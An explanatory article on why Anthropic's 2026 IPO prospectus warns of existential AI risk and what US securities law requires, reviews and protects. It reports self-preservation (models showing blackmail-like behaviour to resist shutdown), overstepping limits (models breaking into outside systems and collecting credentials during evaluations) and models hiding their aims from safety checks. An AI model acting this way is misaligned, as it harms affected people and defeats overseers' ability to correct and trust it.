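# Why Anthropic's warning of existential risk appears in a disclosure to investors

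## The warning in Anthropic's prospectus and the question it raised

In October 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of AI models, filed to sell its shares to the public. The risks it listed for investors included the possibility that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. On 5 November Bai Shipan and Shi Jianzheng (2026) discussed the warning in *Anthropic上市* ("Anthropic goes public"), an opinion piece in Lianhe Zaobao, a Chinese-language newspaper in Singapore. They asked why a matter that bears on human survival is in the end left to investors to judge.

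Their question depends on a few terms from US securities law. An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of its shares to the general public. Before an IPO in the United States, a company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees securities sales and trading. Anthropic filed its statement on Form S-1, the usual form. The main part of the form is the prospectus, which goes to investors and describes the business, its finances and the terms of the sale. The company may sell the shares only after the registration statement takes legal effect, which lawyers call effectiveness.

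The prospectus has a section of risk factors, which describes what makes the investment speculative or risky. Every company that goes public has to disclose its risks, as Mills (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Most of these risks are routine, such as competition, regulation and the state of the economy. Anthropic introduced its own list, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), as things that could harm its "reputation and brand, business, financial condition, and results of operations". The prospectus therefore presents a threat to the human species as a risk to the company.

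Anthropic had been giving such warnings for years before it had public shareholders. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) recounts that the company's seven founders left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to build a company that put safety more clearly first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to weigh its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

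### From confidential draft to listing

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC. A confidential draft lets the agency start its review before the public can read the document. Anthropic did not give a price or number of shares. The submission gave it "the option to go public" after the review, if market conditions allowed.

On 28 September Reuters reported on a leaked copy of the confidential draft. *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) summarised the findings for Fortune magazine the next day. Most of the article covers Anthropic's finances, including revenue of $4.6 billion and a loss of $42 billion in 2025, and $518 billion in future commitments for computing and infrastructure. But the leaked text also referred to "existential risks to humanity". Anthropic had therefore included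 some form of the warning in its draft at least four weeks before it published the prospectus.

Anthropic filed its registration statement publicly on 26 October, leaving the price range and the number of shares blank. In a notice the same day, Anthropic (2026) reminded readers that nobody could buy the shares until the statement became effective. It filed an amended version, an S-1/A, with some wording changes on 2 November. Bai and Shi published their commentary on 5 November, while the offering was still pending and the press was reporting a possible valuation of $2 trillion.

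Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The rocket company SpaceX had set the previous record of about $75 billion in June. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, a little over 17% above the offer price, for a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports the same rise, citing The Guardian. Some reports give a larger total for the money raised. The Beijing News' *拿下史上最大IPO，谁有权定义AI安全边界？* (2026), a commentary on who may define the safety limits of AI, includes a $26 billion private placement and arrives at about $107.3 billion.

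The "investors" in Bai and Shi's question included individuals buying for their own accounts as well as professionals. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for these individuals, known as retail investors. At the offer price, that is as much as $16 billion of stock.

### The text of the warning

The widely reported phrase about existential risk is a small part of a long sentence, which ABC News printed in full. Anthropic writes that concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and also by regulators, policymakers and others in the industry, about what "sufficiently advanced AI systems could" do. It then adds a condition, "if not developed, deployed, and operated with appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures", before naming the "catastrophic or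 existential risks to humanity". It ends by singling out systems that are "misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy".

Most of this was lost when others repeated the warning. Bai and Shi write that people online had shortened the sentence to "the company admits its product may end humanity", a version they found even more alarming. Journalists also shortened it, though by less. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) calls the warning "a striking admission". ABC News said at the top of its article that Anthropic's own products could pose the risk, and quoted the whole sentence further down.

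The online version of the warning is inaccurate in several ways. The sentence in the filing is about sufficiently advanced AI systems built by anyone, including competitors, and Anthropic does not say there that any model it now sells is advanced enough. The danger described depends on a failure to take proper precautions. "Admits" is also the wrong verb, because the company is reporting a concern held by various people, including some of its own staff.

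The online version is not absurd, though. Those members of staff include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Huamani reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, writing that both it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Anthropic also makes the danger depend on the absence of "appropriate safeguards", but concedes elsewhere in the prospectus that the safeguards it has deployed against misuse and misbehaviour "are incomplete" and that people have got round them before. An investor who read the two passages together would find little assurance that Anthropic could provide appropriate safeguards when they mattered, although incomplete safeguards on today's models do not mean that those on a far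 stronger future model will be inadequate.

Anthropic hedged its hopes in much the same way. In the opening of the prospectus, it ranks AI among "the most consequential technologies in human history" and says it could bring faster science, higher economic growth and cures for major diseases, all "if managed well". Both the promise and the warning depend on how well AI is managed, and the prospectus offers investors shares in one of the companies managing it.

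### The other AI risks in the filing

Anthropic surrounded the existential sentence with AI risks that are nearer to hand, and it wrote about several of them in its own voice.

Some of the risks in the prospectus concern how people might misuse the models. Anthropic listed "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks", and said that attackers have already used AI to discover vulnerabilities and evade detection. More gravely, it told investors that its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons, and that it expects the same of later models. It also warned that AI could concentrate wealth and power within and between countries, and that authoritarian governments could use it for surveillance.

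Other entries concern what the models might do without being told to. Anthropic says that AI systems are already taking "consequential actions with less human oversight", and that there is a risk they will "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It gives three possible causes: misalignment, where a system's aims diverge from what people intended; a mistake in how people specify the objective; and "self-preserving behaviors", in which a system acts to keep itself running. According to Mills, Anthropic acknowledged that AI models, including its own, have exhibited behaviour resembling blackmail, such as attempts to resist being shut down.

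The prospectus also describes incidents in which four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can hack. In one incident, a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, collected further credentials, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic wrote that it found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. That offers some reassurance about the models' goals but less about whether they can be contained, since they did the damage while doing what their testers had asked.

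Anthropic also acknowledged limits to its own checking. Nolan reports that the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their aims or actions, and Anthropic warned that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Models can now work on their own faster than human reviewers may be able to follow. They write much of the company's code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Anthropic added that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. AP's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) highlighted this point and noted that Anthropic presents the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the risks.

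One entry concerns insurance. Anthropic wrote that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be more than any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could cover. For a shareholder, this may be the most practical of the warnings, because it includes disasters well short of extinction, after which the company would still exist to pay for the damage.

The passages on hacking, blackmail-like behaviour and concealment describe things that Anthropic's models have already done, whereas in the famous sentence about existential risk Anthropic relays a worry about systems that may not exist yet. Readers who went straight to the end of humanity missed these passages, which are stronger evidence.

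### How long the risk section is

Journalists gave slightly different page counts for the risk factors. ABC News put them at about 90 pages of roughly 300, and Nolan at about 94. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* gives 93 pages out of 335, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) gives "nearly 100 pages". All of them counted the public filing of 26 October, not the September draft. The risk factors begin on page 26 and take up somewhat under a third of the document on any of these counts.

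Word counts allow a fairer comparison than page counts. A chart published with the article by Mills puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, and 15,600 for Meta. Anthropic's section is thus about four and a half times as long as Meta's but only about 40% longer than Quantinuum's. The chart covers only selected technology companies, so it does not show whether Anthropic's risk section is the longest of any offering.

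Companies planning to go public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, Jay Ritter, a professor at the University of Florida who studies IPOs, told CBS News, so the length of Anthropic's disclosure is not by itself a sign of alarm. Much of Anthropic's list would look familiar in any large technology filing. The company has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases, some with minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their usage quickly. It is also in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which has designated it a supply-chain risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing closely and found much of it pro forma and often repeated. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that existential risk gets only a brief mention, in the passive voice. The seventy thousand words reflect how many ways a very large and unusual business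 could lose money, and are a poor guide to how much weight Anthropic gives to extinction.

### The commentary in Lianhe Zaobao

Bai and Shi handled the wording more carefully than most. They kept the condition about missing safeguards and the reference to sufficiently advanced systems, and printed the English phrase beside their translation. They translated "existential" as 毁灭性, which is closer to "destructive" or "annihilating". The English term is a little broader because it also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they might have achieved.

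Bai and Shi begin with the mismatch between the warning's subject and its place in an investor disclosure. They write that this passage in the risk disclosures caused more discussion than even the reported valuation of up to $2 trillion. They call the matter one of the century, and ask why people deciding whether to buy a stock should be the ones to judge it. Others had raised different doubts about the offering. Stan reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei in October that the IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system. Her concern was the effect of the shares on markets, while Bai and Shi were asking about the technology and who gets to decide whether its dangers are acceptable.

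Their short answer is that the reason is legal. The SEC's registration system is based on full disclosure. The agency mainly examines whether a company's disclosures meet the requirements, and does not approve or endorse the company's investment value or profitability. Once the disclosures comply, the registration statement takes effect and the IPO goes ahead. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus supports this explanation with a notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has "approved or disapproved of these securities". Their last step is slightly simplified, because an effective registration statement permits a sale but does not require one, and Anthropic had said in June that the offering would also depend on market conditions.

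The answer is right about what the SEC does, and it corrects the mistaken idea that someone at the agency weighed the survival of humanity against $81 billion and let the sale proceed. But from a rule that keeps the SEC from judging the danger, it doesn't follow that investors are the right people to judge it, or that no other authority should.

Bai and Shi also consider Anthropic's motives. They cite the American academic Cal Newport, who uses the term "doom marketing" for technology companies that warn of catastrophe while pressing ahead with commercialisation. Bai and Shi think the criticism deserves attention. They argue that the more a company stresses that its technology could transform or even destroy the world, the more powerful and unmissable that technology can sometimes seem, so a risk warning may also serve as a story that attracts attention and raises the company's valuation.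 They present this as a possibility and do not accuse Anthropic of writing the warning for that purpose.

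## What the SEC checks and what it does not decide

The disclosure system that Bai and Shi described rests on the Securities Act of 1933. Anthropic went through the Act's procedure between June and November 2026. The procedure never required anyone at the SEC to decide whether Anthropic's technology was safe enough or whether its shares were a good investment.

### Filing, review and amendment

Section 5 of the Act (*Prohibitions relating to interstate commerce and the mails*) prohibits selling shares before the registration statement takes effect. A company can generally start making offers once it has filed the statement. Between filing on 26 October and effectiveness on 18 November, Anthropic could therefore show investors its prospectus and find out how much they might buy. In June it was not yet free to make public offers, so it stated that its announcement was "not an offer to sell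 securities".

Section 7 of the Act governs what a registration statement must contain. Congress attached a list of required items to the Act and let the SEC add others by rule when it finds them "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". The SEC used this power to require risk factors. The power is broad, but it covers only what companies must tell investors. Under section 6, the chief executive, the senior finance and accounting officers and a majority of the board must sign the statement. As chief executive, Dario Amodei therefore had to sign the document that contains the warning.

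SEC staff had Anthropic's draft for nearly five months before the public filing. The Division of Corporation Finance reviews such filings, some more closely than others, according to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019). A review may cover the whole document, only the financial statements, or a single issue. Staff concentrate on disclosures that appear to conflict with SEC rules or accounting standards, and on passages that seem materially deficient in explanation or clarity.

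If SEC staff think a disclosure falls short, they send the company a comment letter. They may ask for background information to help them understand a passage, or ask the company to revise or expand it. The company usually answers each comment in a letter and amends its filing where necessary, and staff may then send further comments. The company can also dispute a comment, if necessary up to the director of the Division of Corporation Finance. Often an explanation settles the point without a change to the text, and staff finish many reviews without sending any comments.

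To check that the sentence on existential risk was clear and complete, staff might have asked who inside Anthropic had raised the concern, or which safeguards the company had in mind. The review does not consider whether the risk is acceptable, because the Division "does not evaluate the merits of any transaction" or decide whether an investment suits a particular investor.

The SEC does not judge whether an offering's price is fair, so Anthropic and its underwriters, the banks that handle the sale, could base the price on what investors were willing to pay. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still left the price blank. The company later gave regulators a price range and said it planned to raise around $61 billion, according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*. Under the final terms, it raised about a third more.

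### How a registration statement takes effect

Under section 8(a), in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a registration statement can take effect on the twentieth day after filing without any action by the SEC. If the company amends the statement before then, the count starts again, unless the SEC has consented to the amendment or ordered it. On this timetable, Anthropic's filing of 26 October would have taken effect on 15 November, and the amendment of 2 November would have moved the date to 22 November.

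Companies usually give up the automatic date by including a "delaying amendment", a paragraph on the front page of the filing. Anthropic's postponed effectiveness until the company filed a further amendment to start the twenty-day count, or until the SEC set a date. The delay lets a company time the sale to market conditions and avoid selling shares based on a document that SEC staff still think is deficient.

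Once the company has dealt with the staff's comments, it and its managing underwriters ask the SEC to make the statement effective on a particular day, or even at a particular hour. Lawyers call this acceleration. Under Rule 461 (*Acceleration of effective date* in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations), the SEC's general policy is to grant the request as soon as possible after any necessary amendments. The SEC's commissioners have delegated this decision to the staff, so they do not normally vote on it.

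The SEC declared Anthropic's registration statement effective on 18 November, and Anthropic (2026) announced the price the same day. Anthropic (2026) reported that by the time the sale closed on 20 November, the underwriters had exercised an option to buy another 147 million shares. This brought the offering to 1.127 billion shares, or about $93.5 billion at the offer price.

### What the SEC can do about a poor filing

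Much of the staff's influence comes from their control over timing. A company that wants to sell its shares on a chosen day needs the staff to agree to that day, so it has a strong reason to answer their comments properly. If a filing has serious deficiencies, the staff can delay their review until the company fixes them, as the SEC explained in *Division to Release through EDGAR Serious Deficiencies Letters* (2018).

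SEC staff can also refuse to accelerate the registration's effective date. Rule 461 allows this for some problems with the prospectus itself, for instance when investors have received a materially inaccurate preliminary version. Staff may also refuse when the SEC is investigating the company or one of its underwriters, when an underwriter does not meet the financial requirements for its business, or when insiders' trading may have artificially affected the share price. The rule does not list harm that the company's products might do, but its list is open-ended, so the omission does not by itself settle whether staff could refuse on that ground.

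The first ground for refusal on the list is that the company has made no genuine effort to keep its prospectus "reasonably concise, readable" and in plain English. Under the rule's wording, the length of Anthropic's risk section was closer to a reason for refusal than anything the company wrote about human extinction, though nothing suggests that staff objected to the length.

The SEC's formal powers are stronger but narrower. Under Section 8(b), it can issue a refusal order, which prevents a registration statement from taking effect, if the statement appears "on its face incomplete or inaccurate in any material respect". A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The SEC must notify the company within ten days of the filing and give it a hearing. Under Section 8(d), it can issue a stop order, which suspends the registration statement's effectiveness, at any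 time, even after the shares have begun trading. It can do this if the registration statement misstates a material fact, or omits one that the law requires or that readers need to avoid being misled by the rest. While either order is in force, the company may not even offer the shares.

To decide whether to issue a stop order, the SEC may open an examination, demand the company's books and question people under oath. If the company or an underwriter obstructs the examination, the SEC may also issue a stop order for that reason alone, regardless of the filing's text.

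A company can end either kind of order by correcting its registration statement as the order requires, without changing its business. The SEC must then declare that the statement has been corrected, and Congress gave the agency no discretion to demand more.

If Anthropic had left out the incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems, and those incidents were material, the SEC would have had a ground for an order. Anthropic described them, so that ground never arose, however worrying the incidents may be. The same applies to the sentence on existential risk. As long as what Anthropic wrote is accurate and leaves out nothing material, section 8 contains no basis for stopping the sale, even if the danger disclosed is severe.

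This also limits what critics could achieve by appealing to the SEC. Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, argues largely from the company's finances. Anthropic has about $895 billion in contractual commitments, he writes, including at least $582 billion that it cannot cancel, against $96 billion in cash. He fears that workers, small investors and pensioners will bear the losses. But he takes the commitments from Anthropic's own filings, and if Anthropic has disclosed them properly, they are not a ground for a refusal order, even if a reader thinks them reckless. Scherer also complains that AI companies' finances are too murky for outsiders to assess accurately. That complaint fits the SEC's powers better, because staff can act on an unclear account of a material fact.

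### How far "the public interest" reaches

Section 8(a) seems to leave room for a wider judgement. When the SEC considers bringing an effective date forward, it must have "due regard" to the information already available about the company, to how easily investors can understand the securities, and "to the public interest and the protection of investors". Human survival is a matter of public interest in any ordinary sense of the phrase, so one could argue that the SEC should have refused to bring the date forward until Anthropic had shown that its safeguards were adequate.

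The SEC took a much narrower view of "the public interest" a year before Anthropic's public filing. The SEC's policy statement *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements* (2025) concerns provisions that make shareholders take their legal claims against a company to private arbitration instead of court. To decide whether such a provision could be a reason to refuse acceleration, the commissioners first had to define the public interest, and they concluded that it covers only matters over which the SEC has authority under the federal securities laws.

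They based this on several court decisions. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court held that an energy regulator's duty to the public interest did not allow it to make rules against employment discrimination by the companies it regulated. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990), a federal appeals court held that the SEC could not use similar words to override the states' regulation of corporate law. In 2025, the Supreme Court repeated the general principle that "public interest" in a regulatory statute takes its meaning from the purposes of that statute and does not mean the general public welfare.

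The case about the energy regulator is the closest parallel. The regulator could not use a law about energy to make rules against discrimination at work, even though such discrimination seriously harmed the public. By the same reasoning, the SEC cannot use a law about securities to decide how dangerous an AI model may be. None of these decisions concerned a dangerous product, so applying them to Anthropic is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

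Practice has been less consistent than this account implies. The 2025 statement reversed a staff practice that went back to 1990, according to Mondaq's *Acceleration of Registration Statement Effectiveness*. Under that practice, companies could not count on acceleration if they wanted a mandatory arbitration provision, even a fully disclosed one. The commissioners adopted the change by three votes to one, as the law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *SEC Issues Policy Statement Permitting Arbitration Clauses in Registration Statements* (2025). A future Commission could take a wider view again. But the old practice concerned investors' ability to enforce the securities laws in court, and refusing acceleration over the safety of a company's products would go much further.

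A refusal to accelerate also does not prohibit an offering. The company can file the further amendment mentioned on its cover page, and after twenty days its registration statement takes effect without any decision by the staff. To prevent that, the SEC would need to issue a refusal order or a stop order, which requires one of the grounds in section 8. Waiting would be awkward for an offering as large as Anthropic's, since the market could fall in the meantime. Staff can therefore put real pressure on a company by refusing to accelerate, but they cannot use that pressure to ban a business that has made full disclosure.

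### Why "SEC approval" is the wrong phrase

In the "approved or disapproved" notice on the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic also says that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and warns that any claim to the contrary is a criminal offence.

The notice is based on section 23 of the Act, titled *Unlawful representations* in the U.S. Code. Under this section, the filing or effectiveness of a registration statement, or the absence of a stop order, does not count as a finding by the SEC that the statement is true. Nor does it mean that the SEC has "passed upon the merits of, or given approval to, such security". It is unlawful to tell a prospective buyer otherwise.

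SEC staff can spend months checking whether a prospectus complies with the rules, yet the agency disclaims any view on whether it is accurate or adequate. This is because staff mostly check the document itself. They compare what the company has written with what the rules require, and ask about anything that looks wrong, unclear or missing. They do not audit the accounts or test AI models, so a prospectus can be clear, consistent and apparently complete, and still be false. When Anthropic writes that it found no evidence of its models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks, staff can ask what it looked for and how, but in an ordinary review they depend largely on the company's answer.

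The SEC says that its review does not guarantee that a disclosure is complete and accurate, and that responsibility lies with the company and the others who prepare the filing. They also face legal liability for errors, so they have a reason to be careful even if the SEC's staff might miss a mistake.

Section 23 also bars sellers from claiming that the government endorses an offering. Without it, a broker could tell a worried customer that federal officials had read the warning about human extinction and were satisfied.

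Journalists nevertheless write about offerings as though the SEC approves them. An article on the IPO from the American news site SAN, *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, introduces the changes that would follow with "If approved". The phrase is harmless shorthand in most coverage, but here a reader who has heard about the warning may conclude that an official weighed the danger and found it acceptable. The correct wording is that the SEC declares a registration statement effective. That declaration also does not mean the SEC thought the warning was exaggerated.

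### What Nasdaq tests

Anthropic also needed a stock exchange to accept its shares, and it applied to the Nasdaq Global Select Market. Unlike the SEC, an exchange sets standards that a company must meet. But Nasdaq's financial and trading standards are meant to ensure that the company is substantial enough and that its shares can be traded. They cover matters such as earnings, revenue or market value, the share price, and the number of shares and shareholders. Other standards cover corporate governance, including independent directors and an audit committee.

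Anthropic told investors that it counts as a "controlled company" under the governance standards. A separate company, controlled by Anthropic's founders, holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from some of its requirements. It also has general discretion to refuse a listing to protect investors and the public interest. Like the SEC's discretion, this comes from rules about securities markets. No listing standard requires a company to show that its products are safe.

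### Whether the SEC's letters to Anthropic are public

As of 5 December 2026, the SEC's comment letters to Anthropic were not yet due for release. Since 2005, the SEC has published its comment letters and companies' replies on EDGAR, its online filing system. It originally waited at least 45 days after finishing a review, but in January 2012 it shortened the minimum wait to 20 business days (SEC, 2011). For a registration statement, the wait starts on the day the SEC declares it effective. Counting from 18 November and excluding Thanksgiving, the earliest likely release date is 17 December.

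Outsiders cannot tell whether SEC staff influenced the warning until the SEC publishes the comment letters. Some form of the warning was already in the leaked draft, but staff had been able to comment for months by then. Anthropic may have changed the wording later in response to comments, or because its own lawyers wanted the changes. The letters could show that staff pressed Anthropic to explain the dangers of its models more fully, that they asked only about revenue and computing contracts, or that they had no comments. If staff did ask for parts of the warning, those parts would be harder to dismiss as publicity.

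## Why the company must state the risk, and what stating it protects

An SEC rule requires Anthropic to describe its risks, and much of the pressure to describe them accurately comes from the threat of shareholder lawsuits. Together, the rule and the threat of lawsuits explain a good deal of what the company wrote about existential risk, and how much legal protection the disclosure gave it.

### The rule on risk factors

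Regulation S-K is the SEC's main set of instructions on what companies must disclose outside their financial statements. Item 105 requires a company to discuss the "material factors that make an investment" in it speculative or risky. The company must put each risk under its own heading and explain concisely how it affects the business or the shares. The rule discourages including generic risks that could apply to any company, and any that are included must go at the end under a separate heading. If the discussion is longer than 15 pages, the company must also provide a summary of at most two pages near the front. Anthropic's discussion was about six times the 15-page threshold. SpaceX's risk factors took up 38 pages, according to AP.

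Under the SEC's Rule 421, companies must write this part of the prospectus in plain English, using short sentences, everyday words and the active voice. Anthropic's sentence on existential risk is 61 words long and begins in the passive voice, with "Concerns have been raised". One such sentence departs from this style but does not break the rule, which requires only substantial compliance.

The company has to work out for itself which risk factors are material, because Item 105 does not mention AI, safety or human extinction. In 2020 the SEC changed the rule's wording from the "most significant" factors to "material" factors, to match the test that courts use.

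The SEC has since begun to reconsider its disclosure rules more widely. In January 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, invited comments on all of Regulation S-K, aiming to focus it on material information. The invitation did not change any rule. A reform with that aim would probably not have removed the need for Anthropic's warning, because Item 105 already requires companies to disclose only material risks.

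### When a remote danger is material

The Supreme Court set the test for materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what a company had to tell its shareholders before a vote. A fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. A fact that the company left out is material if it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected a looser test, under which a fact would be material if a shareholder might find it important, because it feared that companies would bury their shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

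Many risks are events that may never happen, and the Court addressed such events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied that it was in merger talks when it was, and shareholders who then sold their shares later sued. The Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. An unlikely event can therefore be material if its effect would be large enough.

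Suppose a company is worth $100 billion. It has a 40% chance of losing a lawsuit that would cost it $500 million, and a 2% chance that one of its products causes a disaster that makes its shares worthless. The expected loss is $200 million from the lawsuit (40% of $500 million) and $2 billion from the disaster (2% of $100 billion). The disaster's expected loss is ten times as large even though the disaster is twenty times less likely. A lawyer drafting a prospectus has to weigh probability and size together in roughly this way, although courts don't apply a formula this mechanically and no fixed percentage separates material risks from immaterial ones.

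The *Basic* test counts only the loss to shareholders. It measures an event's magnitude against the company's activities as a whole. Shareholders lose their whole investment whether a disaster bankrupts the company or kills everybody, so the test gives human extinction no more weight than an ordinary bankruptcy of equal probability. That is still enough to put existential risk in a prospectus.

The warning was hard to leave out because of what Anthropic's own people had said. Amodei had given an estimate of 10% to 25%. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. After Coxon resigned in September, Hubinger publicly agreed with him, according to The State of AI, a website about the industry. Hubinger put the probability that AI kills all humans within the decade at above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have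 a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". If these estimates are even roughly right, the risk is far above the 2% in the example. Even a reasonable investor who doubts them could find it important that senior people at the company hold them.

The same website observed that Anthropic had been able to talk about existential risk for five years with little consequence, and would now have to do so in a document that its officers and directors signed. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) also raised the question of how the lawyers would handle the subject, named the law firms working on the Anthropic and OpenAI listings, and included its own attempt at a risk factor.

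Anthropic was going to list dozens of risks anyway, and leaving this one out would have invited a lawsuit while shortening the disclosure by only a sentence. Its lawyers could have defended the omission by arguing that these views were already public, so repeating them would add nothing to the total mix of information available to investors.

### From a danger to humanity to a danger to the business

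Item 105 requires a company to explain how each risk affects it, so Anthropic had to describe how the damage advanced AI might do to the world would also harm its shareholders.

In the passages AP quoted, Anthropic presented each danger as a risk to its business. It warned that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could raise the likelihood of "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" and so hurt the business. It said it would be harmed if bad actors used its models to cause damage, or if its safeguards "fail to prevent such misuse". It also warned that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", and that this could harm its business.

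Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI (the most capable systems) could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses" even if Anthropic's own models had caused no harm. An investor in Anthropic therefore also bears the risk that OpenAI, Google or the Chinese laboratories will be careless.

A catastrophe could also cost Anthropic money in legal claims. The company warns that insurers might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophe, and it would need that cover mainly for claims by people it had injured. Even if it had done nothing wrong, it would have to pay lawyers to establish that.

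The company can also lose customers' business, whether it is strict or careless. In February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Nolan reports that the company had refused to let its models be used for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warned investors that its fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide. Customers might delay or give up purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

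These are sensible things to tell a shareholder, but Item 105 would not cover a harm that never led to a fine, a lawsuit, a new regulation or a lost sale for Anthropic, however many people it affected.

### The argument that the warning is a legal shield

A law that makes a company write such warnings may also reward the company for writing them. Wang Jiaqi (2026) made this argument in *“末日IPO”估值2万亿美元，Anthropic把人类风险卖给了华尔街* ("'Doomsday IPO' valued at $2 trillion: Anthropic sells humanity's risk to Wall Street"), a commentary in the Chinese financial newspaper National Business Daily. It appeared on 13 October, after the draft leaked and before the public filing.

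Wang sees the warning as calculated rather than candid. In Wang's account, Anthropic states the risk in writing so that shareholders cannot sue it and regulators cannot blame it if something later goes wrong. Meanwhile, the founders and early investors keep the high valuation and the chance to sell their shares. They take the gains if the company succeeds, while all of humanity shares the harm if it fails. Wang points out that the draft had 80 pages on risks and only 48 on the business.

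US securities law gives this argument more support than Wang offers. A shareholder who sues over a prospectus must show that it was wrong or incomplete, so each risk the company describes accurately removes a possible claim. Warnings can also weaken a claim based on the optimistic parts of the document. They seem to have done Anthropic little harm, since demand for the shares held up. *Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了* ("Anthropic changed ten things in its latest prospectus, and it reads even more like a horror story"; Liang, 2026) reports a price range of $70 to $78 in the 10 November version. Eight days later, Anthropic sold the shares at $83.

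The suggestion that insiders used the offering to cash out is weaker, at least for the sale itself. According to Anthropic, existing holders sold about 23.6 million of the 980 million shares in the main offering, or 2.4%. The company sold the rest, so it received most of the money. The IPO did give existing holders a public market where they can sell more shares after the lock-up, the period during which they have agreed not to sell.

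Whether shareholders "cannot sue" is a question of law, and the main law is section 11 of the Securities Act.

### What a shareholder can recover

Under section 11, a buyer of the registered shares can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect. The buyer can also sue if it omitted a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Item 105 is one of those rules, so a buyer can sue solely because the company left out a material risk that Item 105 covers. Rule 10b-5, the general anti-fraud rule for securities, is narrower. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that an omission violates the part of that rule about misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

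Section 11 also imposes unusually strict liability on the company that issues the shares. A buyer does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or even that it was careless. Most buyers do not have to prove they read the prospectus. Directors and underwriters can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the document was accurate, but the company cannot use that defence.

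The damages are the price the buyer paid, capped at the offer price, minus what the shares were worth when the buyer sued. If the buyer sold the shares earlier, the sale price replaces that value. The company can reduce the damages by proving that some of the fall had other causes. For example, if a buyer paid an offer price of $83 for each Anthropic share and the shares were worth $30 when the lawsuit began, the damages would be $53 a share before any such reduction.

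| Who is suing, and what happened | Most they can recover per share under section 11 |
| --- | --- |
| A buyer at $83; the prospectus described the danger accurately, and the danger came about | Nothing |
| A buyer at $83; the prospectus was misleading, and this caused the whole fall | $53 |
| A buyer at $83; the prospectus was misleading, but Anthropic proves that $40 of the fall came from a general market crash | $13 |
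| A buyer at $111.50 on the first day of trading; the prospectus was misleading, and this caused the whole fall | $53 |
| A person whom an AI model injured and who never owned a share | Nothing |

Wang is right about the first row. If Anthropic has described a danger fully and accurately and it comes about, the shareholder bears the loss, because the law treats the danger as a risk the shareholder accepted when buying.

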